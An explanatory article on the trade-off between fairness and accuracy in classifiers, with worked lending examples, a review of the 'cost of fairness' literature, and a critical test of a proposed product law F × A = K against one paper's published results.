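# Does the trade-off between fairness and accuracy follow a general law?

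## What do fairness, accuracy and the "cost of fairness" mean?

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts people into two classes, such as "will repay the loan" and "will default". Banks, hospitals and public authorities base decisions on these rules, and a computer program usually derives them from records of past cases. A classifier can favour one demographic group over another even if nobody intended it to. Group fairness requires some statistic of the classifier's decisions to be equal across demographic groups, and engineers have many methods for bringing a classifier closer to it.

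These methods often make the classifier less accurate. Researchers call this loss the "cost of fairness" and disagree about how general it is. In *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes* (2026), Arthur, Yussif and colleagues proposed a "product law", F × A = K, where F is fairness, A is accuracy and K is a constant that depends on the dataset. Testing this law requires precise definitions of F and A, and fairness has several possible definitions.

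### A worked example

A hypothetical lender has 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. A positive prediction means that the applicant is expected to repay, and the applicant gets a loan. The true label is whether the applicant would actually repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, gets the loan (true positive) | 48 | 18 |
| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 12 | 12 |
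| Would default, gets the loan (false positive) | 8 | 7 |
| Would default, refused (true negative) | 32 | 63 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, here (48 + 32 + 18 + 63) / 200, or 80.5%. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive, which is 60% in group A and 30% in group B.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. The lender approves 56 of 100 applicants in group A and 25 of 100 in group B, so the parity gap is 31 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio is group B's rate divided by group A's, 25/56 or about 0.45, where 1 would mean parity. In US employment, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", quoted in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), requires the selection rate of every racial,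 sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, far above the lender's 45%.

The gap and the ratio are calculated from the same two approval rates, but they can rank classifiers in opposite orders. A lender who approves 2% of one group and 1% of the other has a gap of 1 point and a ratio of 0.5. A second lender who approves 90% and 80% has a gap of 10 points and a ratio of 0.89. The first lender is fairer when measured by the gap but less fair when measured by the ratio.

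Demographic parity depends only on the predictions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced two measures that also depend on the true labels in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal opportunity holds when every group has the same true positive rate, which is the share of people with a positive true label who are predicted positive. This rate is 48/60 or 80% in group A and 18/30 or 60% in group B, so the equal opportunity gap is 20 points. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, the share of people with a negative true label who are predicted positive. This rate is 8/40 or 20% in group A and 7/70 or 10% in group B, so the equalized odds gaps are 20 points for true positives and 10 points for false positives.

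These are the common measures of fairness. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent work in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* and listed 11 papers that use equal opportunity, 10 that use demographic parity and 8 that use equalized odds. No other measure appeared in more than three.

A few other classifiers for the same 200 applicants help to show how the measures behave:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Parity gap | Disparate impact ratio | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap |
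|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's | 80.5% | 31 points | 0.45 | 20 points | 10 points |
| One that is always right | 100% | 30 points | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse everybody | 55% | 0 | undefined (0/0) | 0 | 0 |
| Approve everybody | 45% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If 60% of group A and 30% of group B qualify for approval, a classifier that makes no errors approves the two groups at those rates. It meets equalized odds but fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Hardt and colleagues' main objection to demographic parity was that it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ, which can make the predictor much less useful. The "cost of fairness" therefore depends on which definition of fairness is used.

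The last two rows are constant classifiers, which give everybody the same prediction. As Hardt and colleagues pointed out, a constant prediction trivially satisfies equalized odds, and it satisfies demographic parity too. Its accuracy is the frequency of the label it predicts, so the better of the two classifiers, which predicts the more common label, is 55% accurate here. Because this classifier meets any demand for equal rates, however strict, the cost of fairness cannot exceed the difference between the best accuracy and 55%.

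### One method's curve and the best possible curve

The Bayes-optimal classifier, at the other end of the scale, is the most accurate classifier possible when the true probabilities are known. Suppose the lender knew each applicant's exact probability of repaying, given everything in the application. It would make the fewest mistakes by approving everyone whose probability is above one half. Even this rule wrongly approves about three in ten applicants who have a 70% chance of repaying, but refusing them all would be wrong about seven times in ten. In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, so engineers estimate them from data.

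Suppose the lender wants a smaller parity gap and has only the decisions in the first table to work with. It could choose some applicants at random from both groups and refuse them regardless of what the classifier predicted. As the share chosen rises from 0% to 100%, the gap falls from 31 points to 0 and accuracy falls from 80.5% to 55%.

The lender could instead leave its decisions for group A unchanged and approve, at random, some of the 75 people it had refused in group B. Of those 75, 12 would repay and 63 would default, so each extra approval reduces the number of correct decisions by an average of (63 − 12)/75 = 0.68. The gap closes after 31 extra approvals, when accuracy is 70%. Both procedures produce randomised classifiers, which choose by chance between two or more classifiers for each person.

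| Parity gap | Accuracy when refusing by lot in both groups | Accuracy when approving by lot in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 31 points | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 15.5 points | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| 0 | 55.0% | 70.0% |

Each column is a trade-off curve, made up of the pairs of fairness and accuracy that one method reaches as its settings vary. At full parity, the two methods differ in accuracy by 15 points on the same applicants. The better method eliminates the parity gap but widens the false positive gap, which parity does not measure. Group B's false positive rate rises from 10% to 47% while group A's stays at 20%, so that gap grows from 10 points to 27.

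Neither column shows the best possible result. Using payment histories, the lender could approve the most creditworthy of the people it had refused instead of picking them by lot. The frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the best accuracy that any classifier can reach at each level of fairness. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, studied it over all possible decision rules, including those that use group membership. They measured performance by the decision-maker's utility, of which accuracy is one case. They showed that the frontier's position depends on the population, the decision-maker's goal and the fairness measure, but not on the technique that produced the classifier.

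The distinction also matters in court. Wilms and Heitz note that one question in a discrimination case is whether the decision-maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality. A curve drawn within one family of models, such as neural networks or logistic regressions, cannot rule that out, because a better rule may lie outside the family. A classifier below the frontier can in principle be made both fairer and more accurate.

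Authors do not consistently distinguish between a frontier and a trade-off curve. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses "efficient frontier" for the curve that linear and logistic regression models trace as the weight on a fairness penalty increases. By the definitions above, that is a trade-off curve, and it is the frontier only for those models.

### Adult and COMPAS

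Adult is one of two datasets that recur in the experiments. It holds 48,842 records with 14 attributes each, according to *Retiring Adult* (2021), and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traces the records to the March 1994 US Current Population Survey and says that Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated them to a public repository in 1996. By Arthur and colleagues' figures, about 24% of the people earn more than the threshold, so a classifier that predicts "no" for everyone is about 76% accurate. Hundreds of papers have used Adult, but *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) notes that critics have questioned whether results on it carry over to other populations.

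COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. The name also refers to a dataset that the news organisation ProPublica compiled from Broward County, Florida. The usual task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, and the groups compared are Black and white defendants. Here a positive prediction is harmful, because defendants the court regards as high risk are more likely to stay in jail before trial. The number of records depends on how researchers filter the data and whether they count all crimes or only violent ones.

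ProPublica's analysis made COMPAS the best-known case in the field. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled risky, a large gap in false positive rates. Defenders of the tool used a different standard, calibration, which requires that in each group, a share z of the people given a predicted risk of z turn out positive. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, but a given score corresponded to similar reoffending rates in both groups. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct, but they used different measures, and the two groups had different base rates.

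### Where the phrase came from

The figures on scores of seven come from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, the work that put the phrase into a title. Its subject is detention before trial, and its cost is a cost in crime. The authors gave each detention rule a utility

u = E[Yd] − c·E[d],

where d is 1 for a defendant whom the rule detains and 0 for the others, Y is 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, E stands for the average over all defendants, and c is the cost of one detention measured in violent crimes prevented. They proved that the rule with the highest utility detains everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their race. The best rule that satisfies demographic parity, or equal false positive rates, uses a different threshold for each race. Because the two rules in general differ,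 they concluded, "fairness has a cost".

A study of 3,377 Broward County defendants estimated each one's risk with a logistic regression that left out race, then compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants. It estimated that, relative to a rule based only on safety, requiring demographic parity would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%. Requiring equal false positive rates would increase it by 7%, and requiring equal detention rates only among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions would increase it by 4%. The safety-only rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants.

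These percentages are relative increases in crime, so the 9% does not mean a loss of nine percentage points of accuracy. Utility and accuracy are related, though. When c is one half, accuracy equals 2u plus the share of defendants who would not reoffend, so utility and accuracy rank all rules in the same order. For other values of c, the two rankings can differ. When two rules detain the same number of people, as in the Broward County comparison, the one that prevents more crime is also more accurate.

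Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, moved the phrase into general statistics. They asked what the best accuracy is that anyone can expect at a given level of fairness, which is how the abstract of the published version, *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018), puts it. Their "fairness frontier" is a function of the level of fairness τ that one demands:

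cost(τ) = (lowest error with fairness at least τ) − (lowest error with no fairness demand).

Error can be the plain error rate or a weighted one in which some mistakes count for more. The cost cannot fall as τ rises, because every classifier that meets a strict fairness demand also meets a looser one. It can stay at zero up to some value of τ, which Menon and Williamson worked out. In a footnote they stressed that the trade-off they measure is inherent in the problem, not a product of the technique. This is the frontier sense of "cost", the sense in which a general law would be most interesting.

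### From "generally" to "always"

Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that the constrained and unconstrained rules "generally differ". In a footnote, they acknowledged that one can construct cases where the thresholds coincide and the cost of fairness is zero, but they thought an exact match unlikely in practice.

A few months later, Berk and colleagues wrote, without this qualification, that demanding fairness "will always come at a cost of reduced predictive accuracy". The claim appears in their introduction as background, with references to four earlier works, including the paper in which Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote "generally". The definitions Berk and colleagues used also allow an exception. Their fairness penalties compare how a model treats people from different groups who have similar true outcomes, and they pointed out that a perfect model would score well on all of them.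 Fairness in their sense would then require almost no loss of accuracy. They answered that perfect models "almost never exist in practice", which is reasonable, but it makes "always" an observation about the models people actually build.

By 2024 the claim was widely accepted. Barr and colleagues described the trade-off as "generally accepted as ubiquitous" in machine learning, and wrote that making a model fairer necessarily makes it less accurate if it has already been optimised for accuracy. They listed some exceptions, which they called "isolated cases". These included cases where the trade-off was negligible and a 2023 study by Langenberg and co-workers, in which better accuracy on balanced datasets (as many positive labels as negative) went together with better fairness. Arthur and colleagues also cited the "cost of fairness" as unavoidable just before presenting their equation.

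The reason Barr and colleagues gave is that a fairness requirement acts as an additional constraint on training. This shows that the requirement can never raise the best accuracy available, but that accuracy stays the same whenever the most accurate classifier already satisfies the constraint. Concluding that a fairness requirement always lowers accuracy requires some further fact about the data.

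### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Separating three claims resolves much of the disagreement. The weakest is that fairness can reduce accuracy. One population where it does is enough to establish this, and the invented lender's 200 applicants are such a population. Their two groups have different base rates, so no classifier for them can be perfectly accurate and also satisfy demographic parity.

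The claim that fairness always reduces accuracy is much stronger, and one clear counterexample refutes it. Anyone defending it would have to specify the fairness measure, since the perfect classifier in the example satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. They would also have to say whether the loss occurs with one method or with every possible method, because a particular method may lose accuracy on every dataset tried so far while a better one loses none.

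The claim that the cost follows one formula is stronger still. If F × A = K holds with K fixed and above zero, accuracy must drop whenever fairness rises, so any dataset on which fairness rises without lowering accuracy refutes both the formula and the claim that fairness always has a cost. But fairness could lower accuracy on every dataset without the size of the loss following a common pattern. Berk and colleagues took roughly this position in 2017. In the same paper where they wrote "always" without qualification, they compared six datasets and reported that the trade-off seems to depend on the domain and to lack "prescriptive 'universals'".

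A formula must also specify which curve it describes. The lender's two procedures both end at a parity gap of zero, one with 55% accuracy and the other with 70%. Any F computed from the parity gap is the same for both, but F × A differs, so no single constant for the dataset can fit both methods. At most, the formula could hold for the frontier, or for one method at a time with a K that depends on the method as well as the data.

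## Where does F × A = K come from, and does it fit its own data?

In May 2026, Arthur and colleagues published a version of naive Bayes, one of the simplest classification methods, that they had changed to treat groups more equally. They state the product law in a few lines of their discussion of the results and do not test it. But their tables give the accuracy and fairness of four versions of the classifier on each of three datasets, so anyone can multiply the two numbers and see whether the product stays the same.

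### How the classifier works

To judge whether an applicant will repay a loan, naive Bayes starts with the share of past applicants who repaid. It multiplies this by the share of repayers who had each of the applicant's attributes, such as owning a home or having a steady job. It does the same for defaulters and compares the two results. Statisticians call the shares for the separate attributes "likelihoods". The method is "naive" because it treats the attributes as unrelated within each group. But homeowners are more likely to have steady jobs, so naive Bayes counts overlapping evidence twice, and its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1.

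The likelihoods can come from everyone's records or from one group's alone. Suppose 60% of repayers in group A own a home, 30% in group B do, and the pooled figure is 50%. Arthur and colleagues blend each group's figure with the pooled one, using weights set by a parameter α between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the likelihood of owning a home would be 55% for repayers in group A and 40% for those in group B. Moving towards the pooled figures makes home ownership count in the same way for everybody, but it does not equalise approval rates, because fewer people in group B own homes.

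For this step, Arthur and colleagues drew on an older method, two-naive-Bayes, which trains one model for each group and balances the two until both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. *Fairness-aware Naive Bayes Classifier for Data with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Boulitsakis-Logothetis, 2022) extended that method to more than two groups. Unlike blending the likelihoods, two-naive-Bayes is designed to achieve demographic parity directly.

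The second step sets a separate threshold for each group. The lender can lower the usual threshold of one half for group B alone until the parity gap closes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rule under demographic parity has this form, since each group's share of the places should go to its members with the highest probabilities. Their proof assumes the true probabilities are known, but naive Bayes gives only rough estimates.

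Arthur and colleagues tested the classifier on three datasets: Adult, where they compared men and women; ProPublica's COMPAS data; and data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease in a Massachusetts town.

### The equation and its support

Arthur and colleagues report that values of α near 1 give the most fairness, "sometimes at the cost of overall accuracy". They then write that there is "an inverse, non-linear, relationship between accuracy and fairness", which they say the existing literature has reported. The next sentence introduces "the proportional trade-off equation", number 14 in the paper:

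F * A = K

The paper does not derive the equation or specify which measure of fairness F stands for. It also does not report a value of K for any dataset, fit the equation to its results or compare it with another formula. An inverse, non-linear relationship is compatible with many other formulas, such as F² + A² = K.

The paper is also inconsistent about α. The passage before the equation associates high values with more fairness, but according to an earlier summary table, values above 0.5 may amplify existing bias and values below 0.5 sometimes overcompensate for fairness. The passage and the table also differ on whether raising α increases or decreases accuracy. The meaning of α changes too, from weighing group-specific estimates against pooled ones in the abstract to weighing one group's model against the other's in the summary table.

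The citation for the unavoidable "cost of fairness" does not support the claim either. It leads to an article about data protection, which argues that developers need sensitive data, such as people's race, to build a model that does not discriminate. The article uses regression models to show that if a developer leaves out race, the other variables partly take over its effect. It does not show that removing discrimination reduces accuracy. Arthur and colleagues cite neither of the two 2017 works that brought the phrase into use.

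### The Fairness Score

The obvious candidate for F is the Fairness Score, the only overall measure of fairness in the paper's tables. It comes from *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022), which proposed a certificate for fair AI systems. The calculation starts with several fairness measures and takes the distance of each from its ideal value, which is 0 for a gap and 1 for a ratio. For one protected attribute, such as sex, the formulas are

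Bias Index = √( (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n )

Fairness Score = 1 − Bias Index

where d₁ to dₙ are the distances. This kind of average, a root mean square, gives extra weight to large distances. Arthur and colleagues use four measures: the parity gap, the disparate impact ratio, the equal opportunity gap and the false positive rate gap.

The paper defines the Bias Index as the root mean square of the distances, but the values it reports for the original and full classifiers on all three datasets match the simple average. On Adult, for example, the full method's distances are 0, 0, 0.217 and 0.148. Their average is 0.091, which is the Bias Index in the paper, while the printed formula gives 0.131.

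The difference is large enough to change whether a system counts as unbiased for an attribute, which *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* defines as having a Bias Index of at most 0.1. The full method meets that standard on Adult with the simple average but not with the printed formula.

Arthur and colleagues also compare their result on Adult with that of *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, to which they attribute a Bias Index of 0.2641. The paper's actual figure is 0.3114, the root mean square of five measures, while 0.2641 is the simple average of four of them. More seriously, the earlier paper calculated its parity gap and disparate impact ratio from the labels in the training data, while Arthur and colleagues calculated theirs from their classifier's predictions. Their improvement in the ratio, from 0.36 to exactly 1, is therefore a difference between incomes recorded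 in a census survey and the output of a model.

### Multiplying the numbers

The products in the next table are the paper's accuracy figures multiplied by its Fairness Scores, and they do not appear in the paper. "Original" is ordinary naive Bayes, and the next two versions each add one of the two steps.

| Dataset | Version | Accuracy | Fairness Score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Original | 0.670 | 0.776 | 0.520 |
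| Adult | Blending only | 0.670 | 0.787 | 0.527 |
| Adult | Thresholds only | 0.716 | 0.908 | 0.650 |
| Adult | Full method | 0.714 | 0.909 | 0.649 |
| COMPAS | Original | 0.890 | 0.556 | 0.495 |
| COMPAS | Blending only | 0.901 | 0.647 | 0.583 |
| COMPAS | Thresholds only | 0.770 | 0.837 | 0.644 |
| COMPAS | Full method | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.668 |
| Framingham | Original | 0.631 | 0.919 | 0.580 |
| Framingham | Blending only | 0.617 | 0.901 | 0.556 |
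| Framingham | Thresholds only | 0.633 | 0.980 | 0.620 |
| Framingham | Full method | 0.635 | 0.979 | 0.622 |

From the original classifier to the full method, the product in the last column rises by 25% on Adult, 35% on COMPAS and 7% on Framingham. If K were constant for each dataset, the product would stay the same within each one.

On Adult and Framingham, accuracy and fairness both rise, so their product cannot be constant. The accuracy gain on Framingham is less than half a percentage point and could be chance, but the law predicts a fall of about four points. On COMPAS, the full method loses accuracy as it becomes fairer, but much less than the law predicts. If K stayed at the original classifier's 0.495, a Fairness Score of 0.812 would mean an accuracy of 61%, but the full method reached 82%.

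A few pairs of rows fit the law well. On Adult, the full method is slightly fairer and slightly less accurate than thresholds alone, and their F × A products differ by only 0.001. But the two classifiers perform almost identically, so nearly any smooth formula would fit them. Blending adds almost nothing to thresholds on Adult and Framingham. On COMPAS, it raises accuracy from 77% to 82% but lowers the Fairness Score from 0.837 to 0.812.

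### Why accuracy rose on Adult

The original classifier on Adult was a poor starting point because it predicted "positive" far too rarely. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, was 94%, but it identified only 47% of the people whose true label was positive. The full method identified 61% of them with a precision of 87%, which increased the number of correct predictions overall.

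A better test of how much fairness reduces accuracy would first choose the single threshold that makes the original classifier most accurate, and then set a separate threshold for each group. Without that first step, the gain from correcting a bad threshold hides any loss from equalising the groups. The rise in accuracy on Adult refutes a constant product for these classifiers, but it is weak evidence that fairness does not reduce accuracy.

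The same figures reveal something about the test data. A classifier makes two kinds of error: it misses people whose true label is positive, and it wrongly predicts "positive" for others. If b is the share of people whose true label is positive, R the true positive rate and P the precision, the missed people make up b(1 − R) of the total and the wrong positives b(R/P − R). Together they equal 1 − A, so

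b = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P).

For Adult this gives 59%, with the figures for either the original classifier or the full method. The two labels make up 24% and 76% of the whole dataset, so the test records were apparently not a plain random sample. Resampling to balance the labels is common and would explain the difference. It would also mean that these accuracies can't be compared with those other researchers report for Adult.

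For Framingham, b is 62.7%, so a constant classifier that predicts "positive" for everybody would be right 62.7% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the full method. The constant classifier has a perfect Fairness Score of 1, so its F × A would be 0.627, higher than the full method's 0.622.

### K changes with the score

Arthur and colleagues do not define F, so the law might fit the data better with another measure of fairness. The next table repeats the calculation with five versions of F. Each cell gives F × A for the original classifier, then for the full method.

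| Measure used for F | Adult | COMPAS | Framingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Score as reported | 0.520 → 0.649 | 0.495 → 0.668 | 0.580 → 0.622 |
| Fairness Score by the printed formula | 0.425 → 0.620 | 0.397 → 0.658 | 0.577 → 0.616 |
| Fairness Score as reported, with the ratio inverted | 0.570 → 0.649 | 0.606 → 0.673 | 0.577 → 0.621 |
| 1 minus the parity gap | 0.578 → 0.714 | 0.560 → 0.753 | 0.603 → 0.634 |
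| 1 minus the equal opportunity gap | 0.648 → 0.559 | 0.697 → 0.637 | 0.571 → 0.601 |

None of these measures keeps the product constant on any dataset. The smallest change in the table is about 5%.

The third row shows how arbitrary the score can be. The original classifier's disparate impact ratio on Adult is 1.717, a distance of 0.717 from the ideal. Dividing the same two approval rates the other way round gives a ratio of 0.582 and a distance of only 0.418, which raises the same classifier's Fairness Score from 0.776 to 0.851. The ratio has a large influence on the score because it has no upper limit. It accounts for 80% of the original classifier's total distance on Adult and 56% on COMPAS.

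The last row leads to a different conclusion about fairness. On Adult, the full method removed the parity gap but widened the equal opportunity gap from 3 to 22 percentage points and the false positive rate gap from 1 to 15 points. Measured by equal opportunity, the classifier became less fair as it became more accurate. This is consistent with a trade-off, but the product of fairness and accuracy fell by 14% instead of staying constant. On COMPAS, accuracy and equal opportunity both got slightly worse.

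K would therefore have to depend on the fairness measure as well as the dataset, and even on which group's rate is the numerator.

### Could the law hold for α alone?

Arthur and colleagues could object that these comparisons are not a fair test of their equation. The equation appears in a passage about α, so they may have meant it only for one classifier as α moves from 0 to 1, with everything else fixed. The original classifier and the full method also differ in their thresholds, which a formula for the effect of α need not cover. This is the best defence of the law, and the published tables cannot rule it out because they do not report accuracy and fairness at a series of values of α.

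The rows for blending alone come closest to testing F × A = K. If the original classifier uses only pooled likelihoods, as ordinary naive Bayes does, it sits at one end of the range of α, and the blended version sits somewhere within that range. With blending, fairness rose slightly on Adult while accuracy stayed level. Both rose on COMPAS, and both fell on Framingham. Fairness did not rise while accuracy fell on any of the three datasets, but two points per dataset are too few to show the shape of a curve.

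Arthur and colleagues refer to a plot of the effect of α. A first check would be to read accuracy and fairness from the plot at each value of α and multiply them. With their code, someone could check properly by running the classifier at, say, eleven values of α on many random splits of each dataset, once with the thresholds fixed and once with the thresholds reset each time. The datasets are public, but the paper's data availability statement does not mention code.

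Such a test would need a wide range of fairness values, because a short piece of almost any curve looks straight. Suppose K is 0.56 and the Fairness Score runs from 0.8 to 0.9. The law then predicts that accuracy falls from 70.0% to 62.2%. At a score of 0.85, it predicts 65.9%, while a straight line between the two ends predicts 66.1%. With 10,000 test records, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about half a percentage point, more than twice the difference between the two predictions. It would take many repeated runs to tell the formulas apart.

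*Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) illustrates the problem with a different relationship, how unfairness grows as prediction error increases. The study fitted five formulas to its measurements. When the error ranged from 0 to 3, a square-root formula fitted about ten times worse than the others, but it was unclear from the data whether unfairness grew in a straight line or slowly levelled off. Over a wider range, the straight line's typical miss was 30 times that of the best formula, a curve that levels off. A researcher who had stopped at 3 and tried only a straight line could have reported a linear law.

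Varying a single setting can also produce an irregular curve. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) varied the weight on a fairness penalty for Adult, COMPAS and two other datasets. Accuracy generally fell as fairness rose, but the steepness of the fall depended on the fairness measure and the range of weights. Results on German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, were erratic. So even if the product law held for one sweep of α, it would need separate evidence for other methods and measures.

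### Other proposed formulas

No other published work appears to propose a product law or fit one to data. The works that Arthur and colleagues cite describe the trade-off in other ways. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (2021), which they cite for the separate thresholds, starts from a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity exactly, then allows a small deviation and proves a bound on how much the accuracy loss can change as a result. This bound limits the trade-off only near exact equal opportunity.

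Arthur and colleagues also cite Barr and colleagues, who link the size of the trade-off to the correlation between group membership and the true label. Barr and colleagues credit this to Menon and Williamson, who measured how closely the two variables are "aligned". A rule like that could make K informative, because it would let someone estimate the trade-off on a new dataset before training a fair classifier. Arthur and colleagues offer no such rule, so K can only be calculated from the results it is supposed to explain.

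The closest thing to a fitted law has a very different form. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help people who bring discrimination cases in the United States. Few claimants can afford to train a large model to prove that a fairer one would have performed as well, so Cen and colleagues looked for a formula that a claimant could fit to a few small models (at least seven) and extend to larger ones.

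They measured performance by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, and fairness by the difference Δ between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Under their assumptions, the lowest loss at a given Δ satisfies

loss ≤ B − a·log(1 − q) − b·log(q) + a·q / (2(1 − q)) + b·(1 − q) / (2q) + ε, with q = m − Δ.

Here a, b and m are constants that depend on the population, and ε is an approximation error. B also depends on the type and size of the model and the amount of training data. This differs substantially from the product law, in which K depends only on the dataset and a larger model could not be both fairer and more accurate than a smaller one.

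The formula makes two strong assumptions: that belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers everybody's log-odds of a positive label by the same amount, and that the other attributes are unrelated to group membership. Cen and colleagues dropped the second assumption in their experiments. They generated 10,000 artificial records and trained models at 100 weights on the fairness penalty, three times each. The formula fitted the resulting curves closely but not perfectly. Many sets of constants fitted the same curve, so a good fit does not identify the constants. They did not test the formula on real data, and they stress that the shape of the curve can vary greatly from one context to another.

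## Must fairness cost accuracy when both are measured on the same data?

A fairness requirement cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, because it only rules out candidate classifiers. This argument holds for any data and any fairness measure, as long as the population, the accuracy measure and the set of candidate classifiers stay the same. It fails, for example, if a lender chooses a rule using biased labels and then measures its accuracy against the correct ones.

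### Why a trained model can still gain both

The argument compares the best possible rules, but a trained model is rarely one of them. For example, Wilms and Heitz used the Adult dataset to compare PF-SMG, a published method that trains a classifier for both accuracy and a small parity gap, with a plain logistic regression that had a separate threshold for each group. The logistic regression was more accurate at the same parity gap.

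The logistic regression's thresholds used group membership, which PF-SMG did not have, but this does not explain the whole difference. The logistic regression was also more accurate when both methods were set for highest accuracy, where the best rule uses the same threshold for both groups. PF-SMG lost accuracy there because it replaced the sharp cut-off at one half with a gradual one. Anyone using the PF-SMG model could have made it both fairer and more accurate.

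Small samples can have a similar effect. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2023), in *On the incompatibility of accuracy and equal opportunity*, drew 1,000 records from an artificial population with 100 categories of people in each of two groups. They found the most accurate classifier for those records, and the most accurate one that also satisfied equal opportunity on them. The fair classifier was more accurate on the full population. With only about five records per category in each group, the more common label in the sample is often the less likely one in the population, so the unconstrained classifier had fitted some noise. When Pinzón and colleagues repeated this with 100 samples of 2,500 records, the unconstrained classifier was more accurate on average.

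### An example with an exact answer

Another lender has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would repay. The base rates are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the lender can tell from the applications exactly who would repay. A perfect classifier then approves 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, so its parity gap is 0.2.

The lender can reduce this gap only by making mistakes. If it approves a share p of group A and a share q of group B, at least |p − 0.6| of group A and |q − 0.4| of group B get the wrong decision. To reduce the gap to g, the two approval rates must move towards each other by at least 0.2 − g in total. The groups are equally large, so

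overall error ≥ (|p − 0.6| + |q − 0.4|) / 2 ≥ (0.2 − g) / 2.

The lender can achieve exactly this error by moving the rates no further than necessary. Halving the gap therefore lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, and reaching full parity lowers it by 10.

To reach full parity, the lender must make 20 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants. It can refuse 20 people in group A who would repay, approve 20 in group B who would default, or mix the two. All of these options are 90% accurate, but refusing 20 repayers lowers group A's true positive rate to 67% while group B's stays at 100%. Approving 20 defaulters keeps both rates at 100%, so it satisfies equal opportunity as well as parity, but it gives loans to a third of the people in group B who would default.

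Requiring only equal opportunity doesn't reduce accuracy here, because the perfect classifier approves every repayer in both groups. The example also contradicts the product law. If F is 1 minus the parity gap, F × A is 0.80 for the perfect classifier and 0.90 at full parity, so the product rises along the frontier even though reaching parity lowers accuracy.

It is tempting to conclude that the difference in base rates sets the price of parity. A second population with the same base rates shows that it does not. This time the applications give only probabilities:

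| | Half of the group | The other half | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% likely to repay | 30% likely to repay | 0.6 |
| Group B | 70% likely to repay | 10% likely to repay | 0.4 |

The most accurate rule approves everyone whose probability of repaying is above one half. It approves exactly half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity without any added constraint, and its accuracy is 80%. It does not satisfy equal opportunity, because it approves 75% of the repayers in group A and 87.5% of those in group B. The fix that loses the least accuracy is to refuse, at random, one in seven of the people the rule approved in group B, which lowers accuracy to 78.6%.

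| What the applications reveal | Cost of full parity | Cost of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly who would repay | 10 points | 0 |
| Only the probabilities above | 0 | 1.4 points |

The accuracy lost by requiring parity depends on how many people in each group have a probability of the predicted outcome above one half, and on how far below one half the others' probabilities are. Two populations with the same base rates can differ in both.

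### The best fair classifier

Approving an applicant whose probability of repaying is η, instead of refusing them, changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2η − 1. It also widens or narrows the parity gap, depending on which group the applicant belongs to. Menon and Williamson proved that the best rule trades these two effects against each other at a fixed rate, λ. If group A has the higher approval rate, the rule approves an applicant with features x when

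η(x) > 1/2 + λ·(a(x) − s).

Here a(x) is the probability that someone with those features belongs to group A, and s is group A's share of the population. When λ is 0, this is the ordinary threshold of one half. A larger λ gives a smaller gap. With equally large groups and λ = 0.2, the thresholds are:

| What the features reveal about the group | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Certainly group A | 0.60 |
| 90% likely to be group A | 0.58 |
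| Nothing | 0.50 |
| 10% likely to be group A | 0.42 |
| Certainly group B | 0.40 |

If group membership is one of the inputs, the rule reduces to one threshold per group, the form that Corbett-Davies and colleagues found for exact parity. Otherwise, the rule uses the other features as proxies for group membership. In Wilms and Heitz's experiment on the Adult dataset, for example, when the parity gap was 5 points, PF-SMG in effect applied different thresholds to the two groups, although it had no access to the protected attribute.

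For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies the probability instead of shifting the threshold. The rule approves an applicant when

η(x)·(1 − (λ/b)·(a₁(x) − s₁)) > 1/2,

where b is the overall base rate, a₁(x) is the probability of belonging to group A among repayers with features x, and s₁ is group A's share of all repayers.

Both results assume two groups and known probabilities. For practical use, Menon and Williamson suggest training one ordinary model to predict the label and another to predict the group, then using the formula to combine their outputs. Engineers can then vary λ without retraining either model.

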